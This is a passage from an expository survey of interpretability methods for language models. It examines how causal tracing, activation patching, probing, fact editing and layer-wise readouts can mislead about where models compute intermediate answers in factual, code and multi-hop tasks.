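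If a model holds three copies of an intermediate answer and needs only one, corrupting two of them at once doesn't change the output. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the size of the group. In the Imagine prompt, a 32-layer model could store the performer at two positions, which makes 64 sites, 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three.

Summing indirect effects also fails when successive layers pass along a single copy of a result. In the earlier example, the state at "Imagine" carried John Lennon after each of layers 8 to 13. Restoring any one of those six states recovers the whole answer, so their indirect effects add up to six times the total effect, although the model computed the performer only once. A layer's share of the heatmap therefore doesn't measure how much of the answer that layer computed.

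Vig and colleagues measured how much the sum of individual indirect effects can differ from the joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of the individual neurons at the profession word added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. In a different bias test, the sum over attention heads differed from the joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%.

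Part of the gap for neurons may come from the scale. Vig and colleagues measured relative changes in a ratio of probabilities, and small effects multiply on that scale. If each neuron independently raised the ratio by a small fraction and the fractions added up to 4.0, the joint effect could reach e⁴ − 1, or about 54, without any interaction beyond multiplication. That would leave a factor of two to explain in GPT-2 small, where the raw numbers differ by a factor of 28. This calculation is rough because the figures are averages over many prompts. Vig and colleagues also report that their results held under other measures, one of them logarithmic, so scale is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

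The same problem may explain a recent result about written reasoning. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on invented facts about 1,000 entities. The comparison task was to pick the entity with the highest or lowest value of an attribute such as height, and the sorting task was to put several entities in order. Some models learned to give only the answer, while others learned to write out the values first. Pengmei and colleagues corrupted the prompt by replacing one token of the question. They then copied single hidden states from the corrupted run into the clean run and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

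In the models that answered directly, the states that mattered were concentrated in layers 1 to 7. In the models that wrote out the values, no clear sites emerged for either task. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that training on written steps moves the computation towards earlier and more distributed representations.

Redundancy is another explanation, at least for sorting. The written steps in that task repeat every entity with its value, so by the time the model answers, each entity appears in both the question and the written steps. Corrupting one state at a time misses both copies when either is enough to produce the answer. In the comparison task, the written steps contain only the values, so the model still has to take the winner's name from the question, but it no longer needs the attribute once the values are written. Pengmei and colleagues say only that the corrupted prompt has a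 replaced token. If they replaced the attribute and left the written values alone, the total effect would be close to zero, and no site could have mediated it.

Their third task fits this reading. In a two-hop question, the written step gives the bridge entity, but the second relation appears only in the question, and here the map did show strong effects, in the middle and upper layers. The comparison between the two kinds of model is also uneven for sorting. On new entities, with three items to sort, the model that wrote out its steps got 92% right and the direct model 18%, so the clear sites in the direct model belong to a computation that usually failed.

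### Layers that compensate for each other

Both copies exist from the start in the toy model, but in other models a replacement may appear only after an experimenter removes the original. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance for a factual answer in two ways. The first applies the logit lens to what a single attention or feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, which gives the block's own contribution to the answer's score. The second replaces the block's output with its output on another prompt and measures how much the final score changes. For most prompts and most layers, the second number was smaller than the first. One would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a block's output should also disrupt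 the blocks that depend on it. The two measures were only weakly related except in the late layers.

When they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than it normally does. Some late feed-forward blocks, which usually lower the answer's score, lowered it less. If layer 18 normally adds 2 points to the score, and later layers make up 1.5 points when its output is replaced, the experiment shows a loss of only 0.5. Later layers usually compensate only partly. This compensation doesn't depend on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and could lead it to develop backups. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated.

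McGrath and colleagues describe the individual examples as largely anecdotal. They also leave open whether layer 20 restores the missing information or just the score. In a multi-step question, if a later layer recovers only the score of "Yoko Ono", the intermediate result is gone, but you can't tell from the final answer.

Vig and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues use the term "direct effect" differently. Vig and colleagues change the input, and their direct effect is the part of the resulting effect on the output that bypasses the chosen component. McGrath and colleagues change the component itself, and their direct effect is the part that reaches the output without passing through any later block.

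Layers compensate for each other even when the model is undamaged. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream during ordinary text processing. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers' contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated). If these layers built on each other, their contributions should point in similar or unrelated directions. Contributions from layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

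The strength of the next layer's correction also depends on how much the previous layer added. Removing the first contribution therefore removes part of the correction too, and the net change understates what the first layer wrote. In Llama 3.1 8B, a clear correction occurred in about 12 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers for a line break and 8 for the word "sustainability". Numbers and dates were among the tokens with the most corrections, so arithmetic may be especially affected. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the effect in GPT-2, the family that Meng and colleagues traced. Maps from GPT-2 and Llama 3 may therefore not be comparable even when made with the same procedure.

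### The choice of corruption and scale

Every patching result compares two runs, so it depends on how the experimenter corrupts the input. Noise damages all the information about the subject, so in the Imagine prompt it would remove both the song's identity and the fact that it is a song. Replacing "Imagine" with another song title preserves the fact that the subject is a song, so a site that carries only that fact has an effect under noise but not under replacement. Noise can also create input vectors unlike any the model was trained on.

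Meng and colleagues made the noise three times as large as the typical spread of the input vectors. With noise equal to that spread, the total effects were very small, leaving little to trace. They also tried other kinds of noise and corrupted an additional token after the subject. The general pattern held, though some effects were weaker. However, all of these variants used noise rather than replacing the subject with a different one.

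Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, systematically compared adding noise with replacing tokens, along with several ways of scoring the output. They found that these choices could change which parts of a model appeared important. They generally recommend replacing tokens. To score the output, they recommend the difference between the logits of the correct and an incorrect answer. A logit is a token's score before the model converts it into a probability. Probabilities can miss components that lower the correct answer's logit, because a probability that is already near zero can barely fall further.

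A small calculation shows how much the scale can matter. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, and restoring one state raises it to 0.03. In terms of probability, the state recovers

(0.03 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 3%

of the total effect. In terms of log-probability, it recovers

log(0.03/0.001) / log(0.9/0.001) = log 30 / log 900 = 50%.

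Both figures are correct, but the first suggests a site that hardly matters and the second suggests a major mediator. Meng and colleagues used probabilities and Pengmei and colleagues used log-probabilities, so the colours on their maps represent different quantities.

Some experiments use no second prompt. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, ranked the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by adding a small amount of noise to the hidden states at one layer and counting how many school arithmetic problems the model still solved. A layer's score is the share of its original accuracy that the model loses when noise is added at that layer. Layer 6 had the highest score, 0.34, and they infer that critical reasoning takes place in the middle layers while later layers refine the result.

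The evidence is weak. Sahoo and colleagues tested only 50 problems. If the model solved 61% of them without noise, as it did in their larger sample, then a score of 0.34 means it solved about ten fewer with noise. At some other layers, scores were as low as about −0.25, which means the model solved as many as seven more problems with noise. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the noise may suppress unhelpful processing at those layers. Chance is a simpler explanation, and if it can produce seven extra correct answers, it may also have produced much of the peak at layer 6.

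The reported numbers also conflict. The paper's formula replaces negative scores with zero, yet the results include negative scores. The figure caption calls layers 6 to 9 the most important and gives a mean of 0.011. If this is the mean of those four layers, layers 7 to 9 must average about −0.1. If it is the mean of all 28 layers, the positive and negative scores almost cancel. The failure counts differ too, with 44 confident errors in the main text and none in an appendix table.

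Even a clean version of this experiment would show only that the model is sensitive to noise at a layer. It wouldn't show that the layer handles an intermediate result, because noise damages everything in the hidden state, including information about the question's wording. Sahoo and colleagues themselves call the method coarse and recommend activation patching as a finer alternative.

### Locating a fact and editing it

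If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that location should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method they named ROME, which alters the weights of a single middle-layer feed-forward block so that, for example, the last token of "Space Needle" triggers "Paris" instead of "Seattle". On a standard test set, ROME produced the new answer for 99.8% of the edited facts. They took its success, including on reworded prompts, as evidence that tracing had found the right location.

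A successful edit doesn't show that the old fact was stored at the edited layer. The edit adds a new vector at the subject's position, and the residual stream carries it to later layers. That vector only has to outweigh the information about Seattle, wherever that came from. Meng and colleagues proposed that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. They also tested ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, which produced the new answer 99.6% of the time. In a trial on 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, this fine-tuning worked best at layer 1, far below the peak found by causal tracing.

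In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the tracing effect at each layer with how well editing that layer worked for the same fact, and found almost no relationship. The choice of layer predicted editing success much better than the tracing result did. Facts could be edited well at layers where tracing had found little effect.

This is a problem for anyone who uses tracing to choose where to edit. It is less of a problem for tracing as a measurement, because tracing is used to find which existing states carry the information needed for the answer, while editing is used to find where a new vector can override them. But if edits can succeed almost anywhere, a successful edit at the traced layer is very weak evidence that the heatmap is correct.

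### Patching a single direction

A hidden state holds more than the intermediate result, so researchers often try to replace only part of it. They search for a direction, or a small set of directions (a subspace), whose replacement changes the answer as if the model had received a different intermediate value. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) showed that this search can find a direction the model does not normally use.

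A state with two numbers is enough to see how. Let the first number be 1 for John Lennon and −1 for another musician, and suppose that no later layer uses it. The second number is 0 for every prompt, but the later layers would react if it ever changed. The states for the two musicians are then

(1, 0) and (−1, 0).

Replacing the first number has no effect, because nothing uses it. Replacing the second has no effect either, because it is 0 in both states. Now take the diagonal direction w = (1, 1)/√2. The two states have components of 1/√2 and −1/√2 along w. Replacing the second state's component with the first's means adding √2 · w, which is (1, 1), so that

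(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, and the answer changes. The intervention used the difference in an unused number to activate a dormant one. Because the direction distinguishes the two musicians and patching it changes the answer, an experimenter could reasonably conclude that the model stores the performer there. But this state does not affect the answer in normal operation.

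A simple check in this example is to replace the whole state, which turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. It is a warning sign when patching part of a state changes the answer but patching all of it does not. The check is less decisive in a real model, where the state may affect the answer through its normal route and patching the chosen direction may add an effect through a dormant route.

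Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, both in factual recall and in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. They also argue that a one-layer edit can change a fact through a similar dormant route, which would explain why edits succeed at layers that tracing does not single out.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it includes explanations that most researchers would accept as correct. They attribute the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

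This objection doesn't change the arithmetic of the example. Researchers still dispute how often the problem occurs in practice and whether they can recognise it by splitting a direction into a part that later layers use and a part that they don't. A change in the answer after patching one direction is therefore not enough to support a claim about John Lennon. The researcher also needs to show that patching the full state has a comparable effect and that the same direction works for songs and musicians that weren't used to find it. Exchange tests are stricter still, because the researcher must predict the specific new answer in advance.

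## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe shows that a value is readable at a site, and patching shows that the site affects the answer. A researcher still has to show that the value itself causes that effect. The earliest attempts to do this studied grammar rather than reasoning, because grammatical properties are easy to label.

### Readable properties that cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They limited one training set to pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help the networks tell the three cases apart. They then trained a probe to read tense from the networks' sentence vectors, using other sentences in both tenses.

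For one recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It scored 82.9% on the same network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so it couldn't succeed by memorising which verbs were in the past tense.

Most of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, the probe scored only about 63%, again whether or not tense could help with the task. In another test, the networks only had to compare the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Training doesn't necessarily make a network discard information that the task doesn't need.

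### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted a readable property and measured how much the model's predictions suffered. They studied BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe with weights W to read the property from the hidden states.
2. Replace each hidden state h with Ph, where P is a projection chosen so that WPh = 0. The probe can then no longer tell the states apart.
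3. Train a new probe on the projected states, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model predict words from the cleaned states.

As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

At BERT's last layer, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing. Deleting this property barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting the coarse part of speech, such as noun or verb, lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletion lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word-prediction accuracy (0.085), although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

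In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the experimenters masked the word, deleting information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and deleting information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, so BERT may have used this information slightly.

The deletion method was also crude. For grammatical roles, it removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional hidden states. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties, and for two of them random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion. More precise methods, which remove about one direction per label, still showed that all three properties matter, but less than the original method suggested. Accuracy after removing the coarse part of speech was 86.9% with one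 of these methods and 73.0% with the original. Excess damage makes a property look more important than it is, so it doesn't undermine the result for phrase boundaries, where even the crude method did no harm.

A deletion might also do no harm because it removes only what a linear probe can read, or because later layers rebuild the property. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The model may also have already used the information in an earlier layer. With masked words, the part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only in the upper layers. The layers where a probe does best are therefore a poor guide to where the model needs the property.

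In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give a small example of how hard it is to show that a model doesn't use a property. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but deleting the directions for depth had no effect on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner, however, lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further interventions suggested that attention uses the information that probes can read to select the partner.

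### Availability and readiness

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison for multi-step problems, using short Python programs with single-digit answers. They gave each of 16 models 24,300 programs from six families, and their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Every program ends with a comment such as "# The value of result is".

At each layer, they applied two tests to the hidden state at the last position. A linear probe tests whether the answer is available, meaning an outside classifier can read it. Context-stripped decoding, a form of Patchscope, tests whether the answer is ready, meaning the model's remaining layers can decode it without attending to the code again. They insert the hidden state into a new run that contains the closing comment but not the code, and let the remaining layers process it as usual. The answer counts as ready if the right digit gets the highest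 score.

Chen and colleagues call the interval between availability and readiness "brewing". It starts at the first layer where the probe is right and ends at the first layer where both tests are right. It averages 10.7 layers in the main model, or 38% of the model's depth, and the averages for all 16 models ranged from 24% to 42% of depth.

The definitions fix the order of these two points, because the end of the interval requires the probe to be right too. A more informative comparison is between the probe and the first layer at which the transplant test is right, whether or not the probe is. The probe was right no later than the transplant test in 74.2% of samples. If both tests picked one of ten digits at random at every layer, the figure would be about 53%. The probe therefore does tend to come first, but the evidence is weaker than it would seem from the 74.2% figure alone.

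Luck could also account for many of the other 25.8%. The probe's first hit comes at about 14% of the depth on average, with about four layers below it. Four independent guesses among ten digits would include the right one 34% of the time. In other cases the model may hold the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study in which this seems to have happened in five of 72 combinations of task and model. In those five, vectors taken from the model could steer its output, but two vocabulary lenses and a two-layer probe all failed to find the answer.

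An early probe hit doesn't necessarily mean the model has solved the problem. In the value-tracking family, the programs pass a number along without changing it, so the answer already appears in the code. Attention could copy that digit to the last position before the model has identified it as the answer. Consistent with this, value tracking had the earliest first hits (10% of the depth, averaged over all models) and the longest interval (43%, compared with 30% to 34% in the other families).

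### Could the model use the answer earlier in its own context?

The transplant test may fail at a layer even though the model is already using the answer there. For example, the hidden state at layer 8 might favour the digit 5 only slightly. In the original run, later layers can combine this weak signal with information from the code. The stripped run has no code, and the transplanted state is also in an unfamiliar context, so the signal may be too weak for the test to succeed.

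Chen and colleagues ran two checks on the method. In the first, they kept the original prompt and its hidden states but blocked attention from the question to the code after a chosen layer. The curve of accuracy against that layer had an average correlation of 0.978 with the curve from the transplant test. In the second, they used three different target prompts, and the average correlation was 0.971.

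These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from moving the state or from the wording of the target prompt. But they compare average curves that mostly rise with depth, so they don't show that the two methods agree on individual programs. Blocking attention also removes access to the code, as the transplant does, so this check can't rule out that the model uses the answer together with the code before it can decode the answer without the code. An experimenter could test this by deleting the probe's directions during the interval, with the code still in place, and seeing whether the final answer changes.

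The test also misses some answers for a reason unrelated to context. The main model got 1,460 programs right although the two tests were never both right at the same layer. At the last layer, the transplant test gave the right digit for only 28.4% of these programs. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that some answers depend on the original code. However, only the output layer remains at that point, so according to their formula the transplanted state produces the same scores as in the original run. The top answer can change only because of how they process the scores afterwards. They combine all non-digit tokens into one option, and they subtract the bare comment's scores to correct its bias towards the digit 1. With a 15-fold bias, the subtraction can shift the relative scores of two digits by log 15, or about 2.7, which can overturn an answer the model gave.

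### Right at some layer, wrong at the end

Chen and colleagues sort the programs into four outcomes:

- Resolved: both tests are right at some layer, and so is the final answer.
- Overprocessed: both tests are right at some layer, but the final answer is wrong.
- Misresolved: the tests are never both right, and the transplant test settles on one digit in the last quarter of the layers.
- Unresolved: the tests are never both right, and no digit dominates.

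The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, leaving out the 2.7% of programs for which the probe was never right.

| Program family | Resolved (%) | Overprocessed (%) | Misresolved (%) | Unresolved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Choosing a branch | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Nested function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
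| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Unrolled loop | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |
| All | 41.5 | 26.4 | 8.5 | 23.7 |

Which failure becomes more common depends on how a program is made harder. Going from two to four arithmetic steps raised the overprocessed share from 25.4% to 47.5%, while going from one to three nested calls raised the unresolved share from 19.1% to 57.4%. In both cases, the first layer where the probe could read the answer changed little.

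The name "overprocessed" implies that the model had the right answer and later layers destroyed it. Some of these cases may be accidents, because both tests have to be right at only one layer. When Chen and colleagues required three such layers in a row, 74.6% of the programs that had passed both tests still did, and they report that the overprocessed share remained substantial. The subtraction may create other cases, since it can make the right digit score highest in the transplant test even when another digit scores higher in the model's own output.

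A model that gives a wrong answer may still carry information about the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the last layer found the right value in 73.9% of cases where the model answered wrongly, and describes that value as present but not used. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) explains why comparing a probe with the model's answer can mislead. A model could always give label 0 the highest score, while the score of label 1 varies with the correct label. Its choice would be wrong whenever the answer is 1, yet anyone who looked at both scores could recover the answer every time. To show that information disappears before the output, a researcher would have to compare the probe with a second decoder trained on the output scores.

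*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) compares a probe with the model's own output layer instead. On sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave", where the model must work out who leaves, a probe on a 14-billion-parameter model scored 100%. The output layer and the model's behaviour both scored 79.2%. Using the output layer avoids the worry that a trained probe is working out the answer itself, but accuracy still depends only on which option scores highest.

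### Putting earlier states back

Chen and colleagues also tested whether states with a readable answer could change what the model does. In one experiment, they moved states into the prompt "# The value of x is" and let the model choose from its whole vocabulary. States from the first layer where both tests succeeded gave the right digit in 20% to 44% of cases, compared with 3% to 18% for states from lower layers, depending on the layer and the family. This is weak confirmation, because the prompt is almost identical to the one they used to select the layer.

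For overprocessed programs, they took the state from the layer where both tests were first right and mixed it into the state two layers higher, in a ratio of 30 to 70. This corrected 47.8% of the wrong answers on average, but it also spoiled some right ones. In the arithmetic family, it corrected 39.6% of the wrong answers, in a sample of at most 50 programs, and spoiled 40% of the right ones, in a sample of at most 25.

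The result for unresolved programs bears more directly on the probe. The experimenters mixed the state from the layer where the probe was first right into a layer near the top of the model. This corrected 22% to 38% of the wrong answers, depending on the family, and left 84% to 100% of the right ones intact. Replacing each wrong digit with a random other digit would correct only about 11% of them, so the early state probably contains something that later layers can use. A stronger control would mix in a state from a program with a different answer and check whether the output changes to that answer.

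In 65 of 82 overprocessed programs, the wrong digit permanently overtook the right one in layers 22 to 27. Attention contributed most to the change in 53 of the 82, and removing the part of its output that favoured the wrong digit corrected 17% of those 53. Removing a random direction corrected none. The change also came late in the other models, but attention was mainly responsible in Qwen2.5 and the feed-forward blocks in Llama and DeepSeek-Coder.

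### The same computation with and without a loop

Chen and colleagues' most controlled comparison uses pairs of programs that perform the same computation. In one pair, both programs start with `a = 3` and `b = 4`, apply the update `a, b = b, a + 1` four times, and return `a`. The values go from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so both programs return 5. One program uses a loop, while the other writes out the update on four separate lines.

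Averaged over all models, the probe first found the answer at similar depths in both versions, 12% of the way through the model for loops and 16% for unrolled programs. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it never found the answer for 1.6% of the programs of each kind. Yet the model resolved 35.5% of the loops and only 28.0% of the unrolled programs, mainly because more unrolled programs never passed both tests. The depth at which the probe first found the answer would not, alone, have revealed this difference.

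To find its source, the researchers examined 107 pairs in which each update changes two variables, as in the example. The two versions behaved almost identically up to layer 21, after which the loop version increasingly favoured the right digit. They then copied the feed-forward outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the unrolled run. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the right digit's score but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying only layer 26's output closed 59.8% of the gap, and copying that layer's output from an unrelated program closed 29.5%, so about half of the single-layer effect doesn't depend on the matching program.

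In the published example, the two versions also differ in where the starting values appear. The loop version passes them to the function on the line just above the question, as "step(4, 3, 4)", while the unrolled version sets them at the top, before the four updates. The model may do better on loops partly because the numbers are closer to the question. Testing an unrolled program that receives 3 and 4 as arguments on that last line would separate the effect of distance from the effect of the loop.

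## What is the evidence that models resolve the steps in order up the layers?

Chen and colleagues followed the final answer of each program, not the values on the way to it. Most research on intermediate results uses factual questions, and much of it tests one hypothesis: a model resolves each hop in a later group of layers than the hop before. If ℓᵢ is the layer at which the model first represents the entity that hop i leads to, the hypothesis is that

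ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ < … < ℓₖ.

If models resolve the steps in order up the layers, John Lennon should appear in a lower layer than Yoko Ono in the Imagine example. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) calls this the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis and questions it.

The architecture partly explains the order, because a lookup that depends on another's result must run in a higher block. The hypothesis is also that the model performs these lookups in sequence, and that roughly the same layers handle the same hop across questions. A model that had learned to link "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono could name her without representing Lennon.

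### Two-hop questions in pretrained models

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models with 32 to 80 layers. For each model, they sampled questions it answered correctly and questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts. They then used a Patchscope to look for entities at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") and the end of the prompt ("is"). For the correctly answered questions, the table shows the percentage in which the Patchscope found the entity at any layer, and the average of the first layers where it did.

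| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity at end of first hop | Bridge entity at end of prompt | Answer at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
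| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared at the end of the first hop before the answer appeared at the end of the prompt. The average gap ranged from 3.6 layers in Llama 3 70B to 9.2 in Llama 2 13B. Biran and colleagues infer that the lower layers resolve "Imagine" to John Lennon, the middle layers move this information to the last position, and the upper layers retrieve his spouse there.

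To test the middle stage, they blocked attention from the last position to "Imagine" in seven layers at a time and checked whether the model stopped giving the correct answer. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last position with two readouts. At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions. The attention test alone shows only that the last position depends on information from "Imagine", which could be about the song itself rather than the bridge entity.

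The order is less clear at the last position. If the model looks up the spouse there, Lennon, the bridge entity, should appear at an earlier layer than Ono, the answer. But in Llama 2 13B and both Llama 3 models, the answer appeared at an earlier layer on average. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't show the order within any one question. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the Patchscope found the bridge entity at that position in 37% of questions and the answer in 74%.

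The readout also counted as a success if just one of many sampled texts was about the right entity. Biran and colleagues inserted each state into every layer of the target run and sampled three texts each time, or 96 texts per source layer in a 32-layer model. The target prompt asked for a name and a short description, and a natural description of "Imagine" is "a song by John Lennon". If their check accepted a name anywhere in the text, a state that held only the song could have passed. They regard their percentages as lower bounds because a readout can miss an entity that is present, but for these reasons some of the percentages could be too high.

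### What back-patching adds

To test their idea that models sometimes resolve the first hop too late to use the second fact, Biran and colleagues introduced a method called back-patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the hidden state at one position after a source layer, say layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again, and at a lower target layer, say layer 10, replace the hidden state at the same position with the saved one.
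3. Let the model continue from there and generate its answer.

Layers 11 to 20 then process the information a second time, so the model can still use a bridge entity that emerged only at layer 20 to retrieve a fact stored at layer 12. The method requires no training and no knowledge of what the bridge entity is.

For each question a model got wrong, Biran and colleagues tried every pair of layers and counted the question as corrected if any pair produced the right answer. Back-patching at the end of the first hop corrected 32% to 66% of these questions, depending on the model, and back-patching at the end of the prompt corrected 36% to 62%.

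As in the earlier searches over layers, trying so many pairs makes accidental successes likely. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and if each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one pair would succeed for about 39% of questions. Neighbouring pairs are not independent, which lowers this figure, but a model disrupted by patching may output a common answer, such as a large country, far more often than once in a thousand. The success rates therefore show that a helpful pair of layers often exists, but not how much of the improvement comes from a second lookup. Biran and colleagues say the method isn't practical yet because nobody knows in advance which pair to use. They also report that all the answers that were already correct stayed correct under back-patching, but this required only one pair per question that left the answer correct.

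The pattern of successful layer pairs is more informative. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the last position worked best from upper layers into lower ones, which would make sense if the lower layers hold facts that the upper layers lack. Chance would also produce some of this pattern, because a state inserted near the top has few layers left in which to change the answer.

There is also little direct evidence that the bridge entity appears at later layers when models answer incorrectly. Compared with the questions answered correctly, it appeared 0.2 to 3.0 layers later in four of the six models and slightly earlier in the other two. The Patchscope found the right answer at the last position in 33% to 65% of the questions that the models got wrong. In those cases, back-patching might strengthen an answer that is already present but too weak to become the output.

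### Swapping the bridge entity

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) used the same questions to test whether models rely on the bridge entity. One of their prompts was "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". At the last position, they replaced the representation of France with that of China and checked whether the model answered "Renminbi". In a separate test, they kept France but replaced "official currency" with "capital", which should make the answer "Paris".

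| Model | Predicted answer after swapping the entity (%) | Predicted answer after swapping the relation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.35 | 56.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 97.29 | 55.40 |

This is better evidence than a decoded name because the researchers predicted a specific new answer. It suggests that the last position represents the country and the requested relation partly separately, and that later layers combine them. The swap is evidence for the order of the hops only if it happens before the second lookup and the new state holds China but not the renminbi. The success rate may be lower for relations because they are harder to isolate, or because the model has already started to use them.

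Yao, Fang and colleagues also repeated the Patchscope search and got a cleaner result at the last position. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the bridge entity first appeared there at layer 13.2 on average and the answer at layer 18.8. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the averages were 7.9 and 16.4. Biran and colleagues had found the bridge entity at layer 14.3 and the answer at layer 13.5 in the base version of the same Llama model. The two versions differ in training, but it is still worrying that the order was reversed when the same kind of readout was used on the same questions.

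The study divides failures by whether the model could use the second fact in any other two-hop question. Suppose a model fails to name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship, but correctly names the capital when the question reaches Russia through a different person. In such cases the bridge entity was usually present at the last position (60% in Llama and 64% in Qwen), but the right answer appeared there in only 23% and 39%. The bridge entity also appeared at the end of the first hop about as early as it did in correct answers (layer 6.0 compared with 6.3 in Llama), so lateness doesn't explain these failures well. Back-patching helped in these cases, and Yao, Fang and colleagues think the signal is too weak to trigger the second lookup.

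When the model could not use the second fact in any of the two-hop questions, the Patchscope found the bridge entity at the last position in only 18% of cases in Llama and 19% in Qwen. In Llama, it did not appear there until layer 21 on average. For these questions, copying the state from the end of the first hop to the last position usually worked better than back-patching. A failure to move the bridge entity to the last position explains these failures more simply than a shortage of layers does.

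*CaKE* is mainly about editing facts, but its results are indirect evidence about where models use them. After the editing method ROME changed facts in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model got 86.8% of the single hops right on one benchmark but only 17.6% of the multi-hop questions that depend on them. ROME changes an early layer, and Yao, Fang and colleagues argue that such an edit doesn't reach the later layers that perform the second hop. Their method, which trains the model on short tasks that require the new fact, raised multi-hop accuracy to 57.3%. However, practice at combining facts might help regardless of the order in which the model performs the hops.

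### Shortcuts from the first entity to the last

A readout can also be misleading when the model links "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono. The song's title alone may make John Lennon decodable, even when the answer didn't depend on him.

Biran and colleagues' filter against shortcuts removed about 14% of the questions for Llama 2 7B. But it removes a question only if a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", produces the full answer. If an association made "Yoko Ono" the second most likely continuation, the question would pass the filter, and the association could still contribute to the correct answer on the complete question. "The spouse of Imagine is" is also an odd sentence, so it might not trigger the same association as the complete question.

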